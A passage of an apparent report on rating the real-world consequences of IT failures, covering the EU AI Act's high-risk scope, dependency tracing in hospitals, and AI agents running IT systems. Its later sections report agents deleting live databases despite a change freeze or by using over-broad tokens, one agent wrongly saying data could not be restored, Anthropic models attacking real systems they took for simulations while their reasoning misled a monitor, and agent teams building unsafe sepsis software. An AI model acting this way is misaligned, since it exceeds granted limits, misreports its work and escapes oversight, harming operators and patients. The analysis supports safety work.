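A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble says that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" are not safety components. The draft guidelines apply this to AI that detects unauthorised access and to AI decoys that neutralise attacks as they happen.

The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that these systems have no direct safety role. A lengthy assessment of each new version could also delay protection against attacks that endanger patients, which is a practical argument for the exclusion. But the exclusion depends on the software's purpose, and a program meant only for security can still stop a hospital's computers, as Falcon did. If an AI product did the same, its maker could cite the recital, and an injured patient could cite the article on failures that endanger health. The patient would have a reasonable case,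 because a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it.

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a company exempt a system that is in one of the annex's high-risk categories if the system is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
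- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can't use these exceptions. For any other system, the provider decides for itself whether an exception applies, documents its reasons and registers the system. According to the draft, there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk.

The Act's examples of narrow procedural tasks include sorting documents and finding duplicates. These tasks are harmless in most offices, but the unknown queue was also a sorting error. In an emergency call centre, a program that mistook two fires in the same street for one could stop a second crew from being sent. The Commission wants companies to interpret the exceptions narrowly and not to use them where a system materially influences a decision. This program therefore probably shouldn't qualify, but its maker would be the first to judge whether it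 does.

The Commission also says that a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. It would assess AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system. This would cover a procedural agent that feeds an ambulance-dispatch system, but not a group of agents that maintain an office network, because that isn't on the list of high-risk purposes.

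### Why the EU kept the scope narrow

The European Parliament and Council amended the definition because they thought the original was too unclear for companies to apply and might extend the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". They also said complying with the Act was proving more burdensome than expected. The Commission describes its closed list of uses as a way to spare most AI systems unnecessary regulation.

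There are serious reasons to limit which systems are rated high-risk. Almost any hospital system can hurt someone through a long enough chain of events. For instance, a spam filter could hide an urgent message about a test result. If every such system were rated high-risk, people could no longer use the label to decide which systems to check first, and small suppliers might leave the market.

The harder problem is who rates the system. The amending regulation lets the provider, usually the company that sells the system, decide its intended purpose. That company knows how the product works but may not know that a customer's emergency phones depend on it. The customer is better placed to find out, but can easily assume the product is harmless because it has no high-risk label.

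### Which duties apply in December 2026

No company has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Parliament and Council said they postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were delayed, which would have made it hard for companies to show that they complied.

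Other parts of the Act are in force, including bans on certain uses, a duty to support staff in learning about AI, rules for general-purpose models, and most of the transparency duties. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, along with a duty to mark the output of older generative systems. None of these rules requires a phone company or hospital to work out who could be hurt if an AI system running its IT failed. Laws on telecoms, energy and patient safety still apply, whether or not the system uses AI.

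Some systems will escape the high-risk requirements even after the new dates. A company that puts an AI system on the market before the requirements apply has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. It can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private water company could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so the size of this gap will depend on how large an update must be for regulators to consider it significant.

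## How to trace the real consequences of an IT failure

Most formal rules leave an organisation to find out what depends on each of its systems. It can do so by starting from the services that keep people safe and working backwards to the systems they rely on. People who start from the equipment tend to rate its importance too low, for five main reasons.

### Why ratings come out too low

People often rate a device's risk without asking what depends on it. For example, Optus's database listed a firewall near its voice gateways as "low risk". The person who fills in such a database may know the device well but never have met anyone who uses the service that depends on it.

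Assessors also rate the usual effect of a failure instead of the worst one. This is an easy mistake to make with a screen like the one at Springhill's nurses' station. In *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) tell assessors to imagine the worst case, such as a shopping website failing on the busiest day of the year. A hospital might imagine losing its laboratory system an hour after a train crash.

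Another mistake is to count on a fallback that nobody has tested, like BT's backup for 999 calls. Physical backups can also fail. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes a new power plant where a power interruption disabled the control system. The pump that should then have kept the steam turbine oiled didn't start, and neither did the emergency pump. Repairs cost $12 million, and the plant lost $30 million in income.

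Many small risks can also share one cause. One crashed computer on a ward is a nuisance, because the nurse can use another, but the CrowdStrike update crashed many at once. If ten computers each fail 1% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten are down at once is one in a hundred billion billion, but if they all install the same updates, one bad update can crash them all, so the chance is roughly that of a bad update.

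Finally, safety ratings go out of date as people connect systems to each other. The office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant could not have disturbed the reactor without its link to the control system. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a similar problem with an old safety test at a chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Tests had shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. In 2014 the two reacted during a restart, and a reactor exploded.

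### Tracing dependencies backwards

An organisation can avoid these mistakes by working through five steps:

1. List the services that people's safety relies on, such as giving drugs, reporting urgent blood tests or connecting emergency calls.
2. For each service, ask what it needs in order to work, then what each of those things needs, and so on. Include logins, networks, software licences and outside suppliers.
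3. Give each component the highest severity among the services that need it.
4. Lower that rating only if staff have tested a fallback that works without the component.
5. Repeat the tracing whenever someone adds a connection, changes a supplier or alters a fallback.

The third step amounts to a short formula:

component's rating = max(severity of each service that needs it)

FIPS 199 takes the highest value too, but across the information on a system instead of the services that need it.

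Hospitals can start the second step with ready-made maps. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry Cybersecurity Sector Mapping and Risk Toolkit (SMART)* (2025) provides maps of 17 health care functions, including blood supply, laboratories and ambulance services. A hospital adapts each map to its own work and writes in the supplier or product behind every box and arrow, including those for automated steps that staff may not see. According to the council's announcement, 80 organisations developed the toolkit over 16 months.

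The council, a US industry body, uses the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare to show why this is needed. Hospitals and pharmacies relied on the company for payments and for insurers' approval of treatment. The attack delayed care and left some patients paying for their own prescriptions. Almost no organisation had a plan for losing the company's services.

The council's test scenario for the fourth step is suitably harsh. At 4 pm on a Friday, a hospital learns that a supplier's service is completely unavailable. The outage will last weeks or months, nobody can say when it will end, and no outside help is coming. Many downtime plans that work for an afternoon would fail this test.

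### The timing test

Severity is only part of the problem, because staff may be able to act before anyone is hurt. Injury is possible when:

detection time + recovery time > time to harm

Recovery ends when the service returns or a working fallback takes over. The test should use the longest plausible detection and recovery times and the shortest plausible time to harm, because averages would hide cases where a patient is harmed before recovery.

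The Optus outage went undetected for about 13 hours and then took less than an hour to fix, so better monitoring would have helped most callers. But it could not have helped someone whose heart had stopped, because even an alarm within 15 minutes would have come too late. Helping that person would have required a phone that switched to another network automatically. In the Columbus case, the patient died six weeks after the missed appointment, so a daily check for people missing from the queue would have left plenty of time to call the patient.

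An organisation can also delay risky actions to allow more time before harm occurs, but the delay helps only if someone uses it. Google has a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service seems not to need them. In 2021 the program received wrong data and prepared to cut a critical service's reserved resources far below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was notified of the pending cut. The cut went ahead and caused a significant outage, according to an article by Google engineers published by USENIX, a computing association.

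### A hospital login service

Suppose a hospital rates harm as 1 (no injury), 2 (minor injury), 3 (serious injury) or 4 (death). Its IT department gives the login service a 1, because the service only checks passwords and an outage seems likely to delay some office work.

The hospital traces what depends on the login and finds four services: payroll, scheduling, laboratory results, and the locked cabinets from which nurses take drugs. It assumes staff would notice a failure within ten minutes. It considers a fault that takes six hours to repair and a ransomware attack that takes three weeks to recover from.

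| Service | Worst plausible harm | Severity | Time to harm | Injury possible in the six-hour fault? | Injury possible in the three-week outage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Staff are paid late | 1 | None expected | No | No |
| Scheduling | Nobody calls a suicidal patient who missed an appointment | 4 | 7 days | No | Yes |
| Laboratory results | A doctor doesn't see a dangerous result | 4 | 1 hour | Yes | Yes |
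| Drug cabinets | A nurse can't reach an emergency drug | 4 | 5 minutes | Yes | Yes |

The login service's rating therefore rises from 1 to 4. The hospital then tests its fallbacks to see whether it can lower the rating.

Each ward is supposed to open its drug cabinet with a spare key in three minutes. In a drill it takes 15, because the key is in the pharmacy office, and the office door checks staff cards through the same login service as the cabinets. The hospital puts a sealed key on every ward and repeats the drill, which now takes three minutes. A nurse at a locked cabinet notices the problem at once, so three minutes is soon enough, and the hospital lowers the cabinets' rating to 2.

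For scheduling, staff print a list of urgent follow-ups every morning and practise working from it. That also earns a 2.

Laboratory staff can report dangerous results by phone. In a drill, they start 20 minutes after learning of the failure and 30 minutes after it occurs, well within the hour. But they can keep up for only two days, so the fallback covers the six-hour fault but not the three-week outage. Laboratory results and the login service therefore both stay at 4.

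The hospital could lower the login service's rating by giving doctors emergency accounts on the laboratory system that work without the central login. If those accounts passed a test, laboratory results would no longer depend on the login service, and its rating would fall to 2.

### Three established methods

Several established methods cover parts of this work. Businesses have long used business impact analysis to decide what to restore first after a disaster. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) to protect power grids and other infrastructure from sabotage. The laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) sets out what a full CCE study involves. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control.

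| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business impact analysis | The organisation's goals, essential functions and assets | A register of what losing each asset would do | Depends on the number of systems |
| CCE | Critical services, and the assumption that a skilled attacker is already inside | A ranked list of the worst events, the systems behind them, and engineering changes to prevent them | 9 to 12 months for 6 to 12 staff, equal to one or two full-time posts (Idaho National Laboratory) |
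| STPA | The losses to prevent, and a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system | Unsafe actions, and the scenarios that could lead to them | Weeks of engineers' time per analysis at Google (USENIX) |

Business impact analysis is the easiest place to start because many organisations already do it. According to NIST, the traditional kind mainly considers how long an outage lasts and what it costs. Quinn and colleagues improve on this by giving each asset the priority of the functions it supports and by considering partial failures. But they value assets only in terms of mission, finance and reputation. A hospital would presumably count injuries under its mission, but a phone company might not count them unless it added a safety category. Quinn and colleagues call the method proven for disaster planning but cite no study to support this.

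CCE usefully prevents a team from dismissing an event by saying an attacker would never get in. Its sample scoring system is less convincing. The team scores an event from 0 to 5 on six criteria, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The power plant's turbine failure scored 38 points out of 70, although it posed only a potential risk to staff on site. An event that killed several people but scored zero on everything else would get 10 points.

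Freeman and colleagues invite organisations to change the weights, but even the highest usual weight for safety would raise that event only to 20%. Taking the highest severity instead of a weighted sum avoids this problem. Their sample safety criterion also leaves out safety problems caused by extended outages, which are central to most of the hospital cases. The evidence that CCE works is thin. An award entry in R&D World, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, calls it "transformationally effective" in two pilot studies, but the entry gives the laboratory's own view of its product.

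STPA can find dangers that the other two methods may miss, because it looks for unsafe actions even when every component works as designed. An action can be unsafe if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, stopped too soon, or continued too long. The Optus upgrade had several of these faults: nobody diverted the calls, engineers locked the gateway a day before the upgrade, and the lock stayed on for almost 14 hours.

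STPA also has the best evidence of the three. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison of STPA and HAZOP at a fertiliser plant. HAZOP is an older method in which a team asks what would happen if flows, pressures and so on departed from their intended values. Neither team knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommendations but missed a cause of the fire. The STPA team found that cause with less than half the people and time. The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons.

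In an independent experiment, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students among STPA and two older methods and asked them to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The STPA group identified more safety requirements but took longer. Leveson and Thomas, however, say in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that the method has been much cheaper than the older ones. Both could be right if experienced analysts work much faster than students.

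The most relevant trial of STPA for ordinary IT was at Google, where two engineers worked on a pilot part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that if the defects they found had been caught earlier, at least four other major incidents would probably have been prevented. That judgement was made in hindsight, and like the other evidence, it is about problems found rather than injuries prevented. A hospital with limited time could trace all its safety-related services and use STPA only for the few components that most of them share.

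### Does tracing make everything critical?

Almost every hospital service needs electricity, a network and a login, so anyone who traces the consequences of losing them will nearly always give them the top rating. That rating stops being useful if most other systems get it too, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council says a hospital's list of critical suppliers has to be short enough to manage.

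But a service passes its severity only to the things it needs. In the example, payroll needs the login service, but no safety-related service needs payroll, so payroll stays at 1. The same is true of a hospital's donation page or alumni site, however many critical systems they rely on. If nearly everything in a hospital still comes out critical, the hospital has few working fallbacks, and relabelling the systems won't add any.

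A stronger concern is that high ratings could add to staff workload. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 attempts to find hazards in radiotherapy before they hurt anyone. The most common recommendations were new or changed procedures, followed by extra checks. Very few studies proposed redesigning the process to remove the hazard, and the recommendations tended to add to the department's work. If every high rating brings another form to sign, staff will look for ways to avoid high ratings, and Nokia's "no impact" label shows how easily a rating that is too low can go unnoticed.

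Long lists of hazards are hard to act on. In one of the reviewed studies, Pawlicki and colleagues used STPA on a radiosurgery service and got 472 unranked scenarios. Most of the other studies ranked hazards by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10. This shortens the list but can exclude fatal faults. A fatal fault (10) that is very rare (1) and fairly easy to notice (3) scores only 30, below the most common cut-off of 100. An organisation can shorten its list more safely by starting with components that have the top severity and fail the timing test.

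The best response to a high rating is often to remove the dependency, as the emergency laboratory accounts would. A system's high rating doesn't have to apply to every change a person or an AI agent makes to it. Resetting one nurse's password affects only that nurse, who can ask a colleague to open the cabinet. An update to the login servers could lock out the whole hospital, so it should get the full review.

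## What changes when AI agents run IT systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model reads a task and writes a command, then uses the result to write the next one, until it judges the task finished. Unlike a conventional script, which carries out steps that a person wrote, an agent works out the steps itself, so the person who starts it may not know what it will do.

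Agents now write many of the changes that IT staff used to write. At one software company, the share of proposed changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026 (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*). Agents also diagnose faults. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, offers customers an agent that investigates failed releases and proposes repairs (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). An organisation can also let an agent disconnect a suspect computer from the network, reset passwords or change file permissions.

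Hospitals are adopting agents too. In a survey of 250 health care officials for Imprivata, a security company, 28% of organisations had agents in regular use for clinical or administrative work, and another 44% were testing them (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). Bettelheim notes that agents with broad access could change passwords or alter doctors' orders. In the same survey, 72% said that people "at least occasionally" deployed AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department (Brinsa, 2026, *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*). A hospital can't trace the consequences of an agent's mistakes if its IT department doesn't know that the agent exists. The survey's figures may be high, because Imprivata sells products that address the problem.

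### How an agent gets its permissions

An agent can do whatever its login details allow, and it often works through the account of the person who started it. Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. An administrator can instead give the agent its own account with narrower rights, but the agent may also find login details that somebody left in a file.

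On 24 April 2026, an AI agent called Cursor was doing a routine job at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. In nine seconds, it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

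The agent had used a token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. The Daily WTF quotes PocketOS' founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the company had created the token to manage web addresses, and that Railway, its host, had never warned that the token could also delete live data. Railway replied that it offered tokens with narrower access and that this one had the broadest possible. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the difference obvious.

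Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the delay to both. A person with the same token could have done the same damage, but someone who had created the token to manage web addresses would have had no reason to try it on a database. An agent looking for any way to finish a task may try every permission it can find.

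The loop also turns one instruction into many actions. A request to tidy a folder can lead an agent to list the files, write a command to delete those it classifies as unnecessary, and run it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600 files.

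### Deleted databases and a disputed outage

The best-known deletion happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a programming agent from Replit. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told him that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it by hand.

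Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked and broken explicit instructions. This reply, which news reports quoted as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent had also just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

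Amazon disputes the Financial Times's account of an incident in mid-December 2025. The newspaper reported that engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent change a system used by customers of AWS, the company's cloud business. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours, according to a summary in The Standard. The Financial Times also said AI tools had been involved in at least two outages.

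Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But it had told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a service customers use. So a second incident evidently took place, and the dispute is over whether it counts as an AWS outage.

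The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account is consistent with a mistake in the permissions. The agent chose to delete the environment, and its permissions allowed it to. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how many changes were made with and without AI. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

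In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. This is a vendor's figure, and it doesn't give a failure rate because there is no matching count of the jobs agents completed safely.

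AI also seems to have contributed indirectly to the bank outages of November 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked these outages and one at the National Security Agency to badly installed fixes for software flaws. AI models are finding such flaws faster than staff can test the fixes. The report does not show that an agent installed the fixes, so the outages are evidence of the pressure AI puts on IT staff, not of mistakes by agents.

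### Has an agent injured anyone?

There seem to be no public reports of an injury traced to an AI agent running IT systems. The known cases involve lost data, interrupted services and privacy breaches. In Ontario in 2024, for example, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting of hospital doctors through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier. It emailed a summary of seven patients' cases to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked there, according to Brinsa.

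The lack of a known injury is only weak reassurance. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). If an agent had misconfigured the scheduling queue in Columbus, staff would have had to find out both that the queue was involved in a death and who or what had changed it. Identifying who or what made a change is difficult when the agent works through an employee's account.

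### Misjudging the surroundings

A conventional script can run on the wrong computer, but an AI agent can also misjudge where it is and plan its actions on that basis. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

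The models went wrong in different ways:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped when it recognised the mistake, but in most re-runs it carried on.
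- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the exercise included the company, which had the same name as the fictional target.

Anthropic has examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.

In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and that its released products have safeguards the tests lacked. This is a fair point about break-ins, but ordinary work can go wrong through a smaller mistake, such as confusing a live database with a test one, as happened in the July deletion.

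An agent's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the systems that supervise it. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A safer check would determine which system the command will reach without relying on the agent's explanation.

### More changes than people can check

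Agents can also produce changes faster than people can review them. A study by He and colleagues looked at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before they take effect.

The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 1,000 changes at the start, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

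| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,110 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 990 |

People therefore reviewed more changes than before, but about nine times as many went through without human review.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and outages. A steady share of reversals would also be less reassuring in a hospital or phone network. If one change in 100,000 blocks emergency calls, tripling the number of changes triples the expected number of these outages.

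It is less clear that AI-written changes get less scrutiny than others. At this company, they were about as likely to get human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. However, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on GitHub, the public code-sharing site, got no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and puts the typical gap in human review at 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

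A reviewer with twice the workload has less time to ask what a change might affect. Amit Shah, an AI company founder quoted by Forlini, said the person approving a fix sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". More human review might not catch every dangerous change, since three reviewers missed the error in the Optus plan.

### When no agent checks the whole system

Organisations can divide a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the result less safe. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager split the work among eight programmers. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model, using simulated patients.

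The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs, which means they missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.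 A team's good result on one task therefore does not reliably predict how it will perform on another.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams less often tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap across the models, but they explained the recommender results much less well.

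Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part of it.

The size of these gaps may not be typical, because the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found teams less safe, made the two goals incompatible, and tested only Claude models. Still, the behaviour resembles what happened in the Optus upgrade, in which two companies shared the job and neither checked where emergency calls would go.

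### The case that agents shorten outages

Agents could also prevent harm by finding faults sooner than the staff at BT and Intrado did. An agent can read thousands of alarms and compare them with recent changes in minutes, even at 3 am, when few engineers are at work. An agent that isolates infected computers might stop ransomware before it reaches the rest of a hospital, although it might also isolate a computer that a ward needs.

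This argument is plausible, but it needs measurements. Abdelwahab describes Railway's diagnostic agent but doesn't say how much time it saves. A company could measure this by randomly assigning outages to engineers with or without an agent and comparing how long the outages last.

The company would also have to count the outages that agents cause. Suppose an agent halves the length of ten four-hour outages a year, saving 20 hours, but causes one 13-hour outage, the length reported for the Kiro incident. The net saving is seven hours, and that total doesn't account for which outages could injure someone. Much of the time saved in diagnosis comes from reading alarms and logs, which an agent can do without permission to change anything.

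## How much autonomy AI agents should have at each consequence tier

An agent that repairs faults, unlike one that only reads logs, needs permission to change systems. Its freedom should depend on what it can do, what the organisation allows it to do, and what its actions could cause. People easily confuse the three. A more skilful model may make fewer mistakes, but that does not change who gets hurt if a hospital's laboratory network goes down.

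An autonomy level is how far an AI agent may act without a person's approval. Consequence tiers group actions by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, and organisations use them to decide what checks those actions need. The tier depends on the action, so the same agent might restart a printer on its own but need approval to restart the server that the drug cabinets rely on.

### Holding an agent below its ability

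*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil with five levels of ability and five of permission. At the lowest permission level, an agent does one task when a person calls it. As permission rises, it may give advice, then carry out several steps under supervision, then pursue a goal within fixed limits without asking about each step. At the highest level, it runs an operation under a policy that people wrote beforehand.

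The agent's ability limits how much permission it can have. Reviewers ask whether the risk is acceptable at the highest level its ability allows, and if it isn't, they lower the permission and ask again. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil gives two of its AI systems one level less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a person approves the important steps because a bad repair job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision but is only allowed to advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

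The framework therefore depends on reviewers judging the risk correctly, which Zheng and colleagues leave to the company's existing questionnaire. They justify limiting the data-repair system by citing corrupted data and wasted computing. The system handles live drilling data, but they don't discuss whether someone monitoring a well might act on corrupted readings. The questionnaire may have covered this. The two deployments show that reviewers can use the framework, but without error or accident rates, they don't show that it prevents harm.

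An agent's permissions may also need to shrink when its circumstances change, even if the agent itself does not. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed normal markets. A severe disruption makes those tests irrelevant, so the agent should lose some of its authority, and any order approved but still queued should need fresh approval. A hospital could apply the same idea when a neighbouring hospital starts diverting ambulances, because the same server restart is much more dangerous with 30 extra emergency patients in the building than on a quiet night.

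### Adding up the risk

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes scoring each action before it happens. The agent has no credentials of its own. It proposes an action, software scores the proposal and chooses the checks, and a separate program called a broker carries out whatever passes. This protects a system only if the system refuses commands from anyone but the broker. A forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would let an agent bypass the broker.

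The score is a weighted sum of five terms:

score = *α* × scope + *β* × privilege + *γ* × data sensitivity + *δ* × irreversibility + *η* × uncertainty

Scope covers the resources, services and network zones the action affects. Privilege is any extra access the action needs, and data sensitivity is the risk of exposing personal or regulated information. Irreversibility is how hard the action is to undo and how much computing that takes. Uncertainty rises when evidence about the system is missing or doubtful. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with expert judgement, and they lean towards caution when uncertainty is high.

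The score, together with the organisation's policies and local law, determines one of six levels:

| Level | Example | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Diagnostic query | Nothing, because the agent can only read |
| L1 | Restarting a batch of machines | The agent drafts the action and a person submits it |
| L2 | Restarting a program that stores no data | Automatic policy checks |
| L3 | Adding capacity or undoing a release | Review by several automated checkers |
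| L4 | Changing a firewall rule or exporting logs | Automated review and sign-off by more than one person |
| L5 | Deleting audit logs | The agent may never do it |

In He and Yu's example, an agent proposes opening a firewall port to fix a slow service. The action scores 8.5 and goes to L4, so people have to approve it.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 sample actions. It chose the same checks as a panel of three engineers 96.8% of the time and needed human approval for 68% fewer actions than a system that sends every action to a person. The rate of unsafe approvals was 0.4%. If that held in practice, an organisation approving 1,000 agent actions a week would let through about four unsafe ones. The test ran on a single workstation with simulated target systems, and He and Yu call the results preliminary. They also say the score can be too low when dependencies are hidden. The engineers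 may not know about those dependencies either, so the prototype's agreement with them is little reassurance that it handles such cases safely.

### The Optus change, scored twice

The locked gateway at Optus is a good test of the formula because the change looked harmless but blocked hundreds of emergency calls. The illustrative scores below run from 0 to 10, and each term has a weight of 0.2. The example assumes that a total below 3 means L2, a total from 3 to just below 6 means L3, and a total of 6 or more means L4.

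| Term | Using the recorded ratings | Using the real dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 | 9 |
| Privilege | 2 | 2 |
| Data sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 6 |
| **Weighted total** | **1.0** | **3.6** |
| **Level** | **L2** | **L3** |

With the recorded ratings of "no impact" and "low risk", an agent could have locked the gateway after only automatic policy checks. Rescoring the change with the real dependencies makes its scope very large, because the gateway carried emergency calls from several states, and raises its uncertainty, because nobody had tested where those calls would go. But the lock needed no extra privileges and exposed no private data, and engineers could undo it in minutes. The low scores on these three factors bring the total down to 3.6, so the change still needs no human approval. Raising both scope and uncertainty to the maximum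 gives only 4.6.

A missing term makes this worse, because nothing in the formula asks whether anyone could be injured. Suppose Optus had added injury as a sixth term, scored it 10, and given all six terms equal weight. The total would be 4.7, which is still L3. For the change to reach L4, injury would need at least 37.5% of the total weight:

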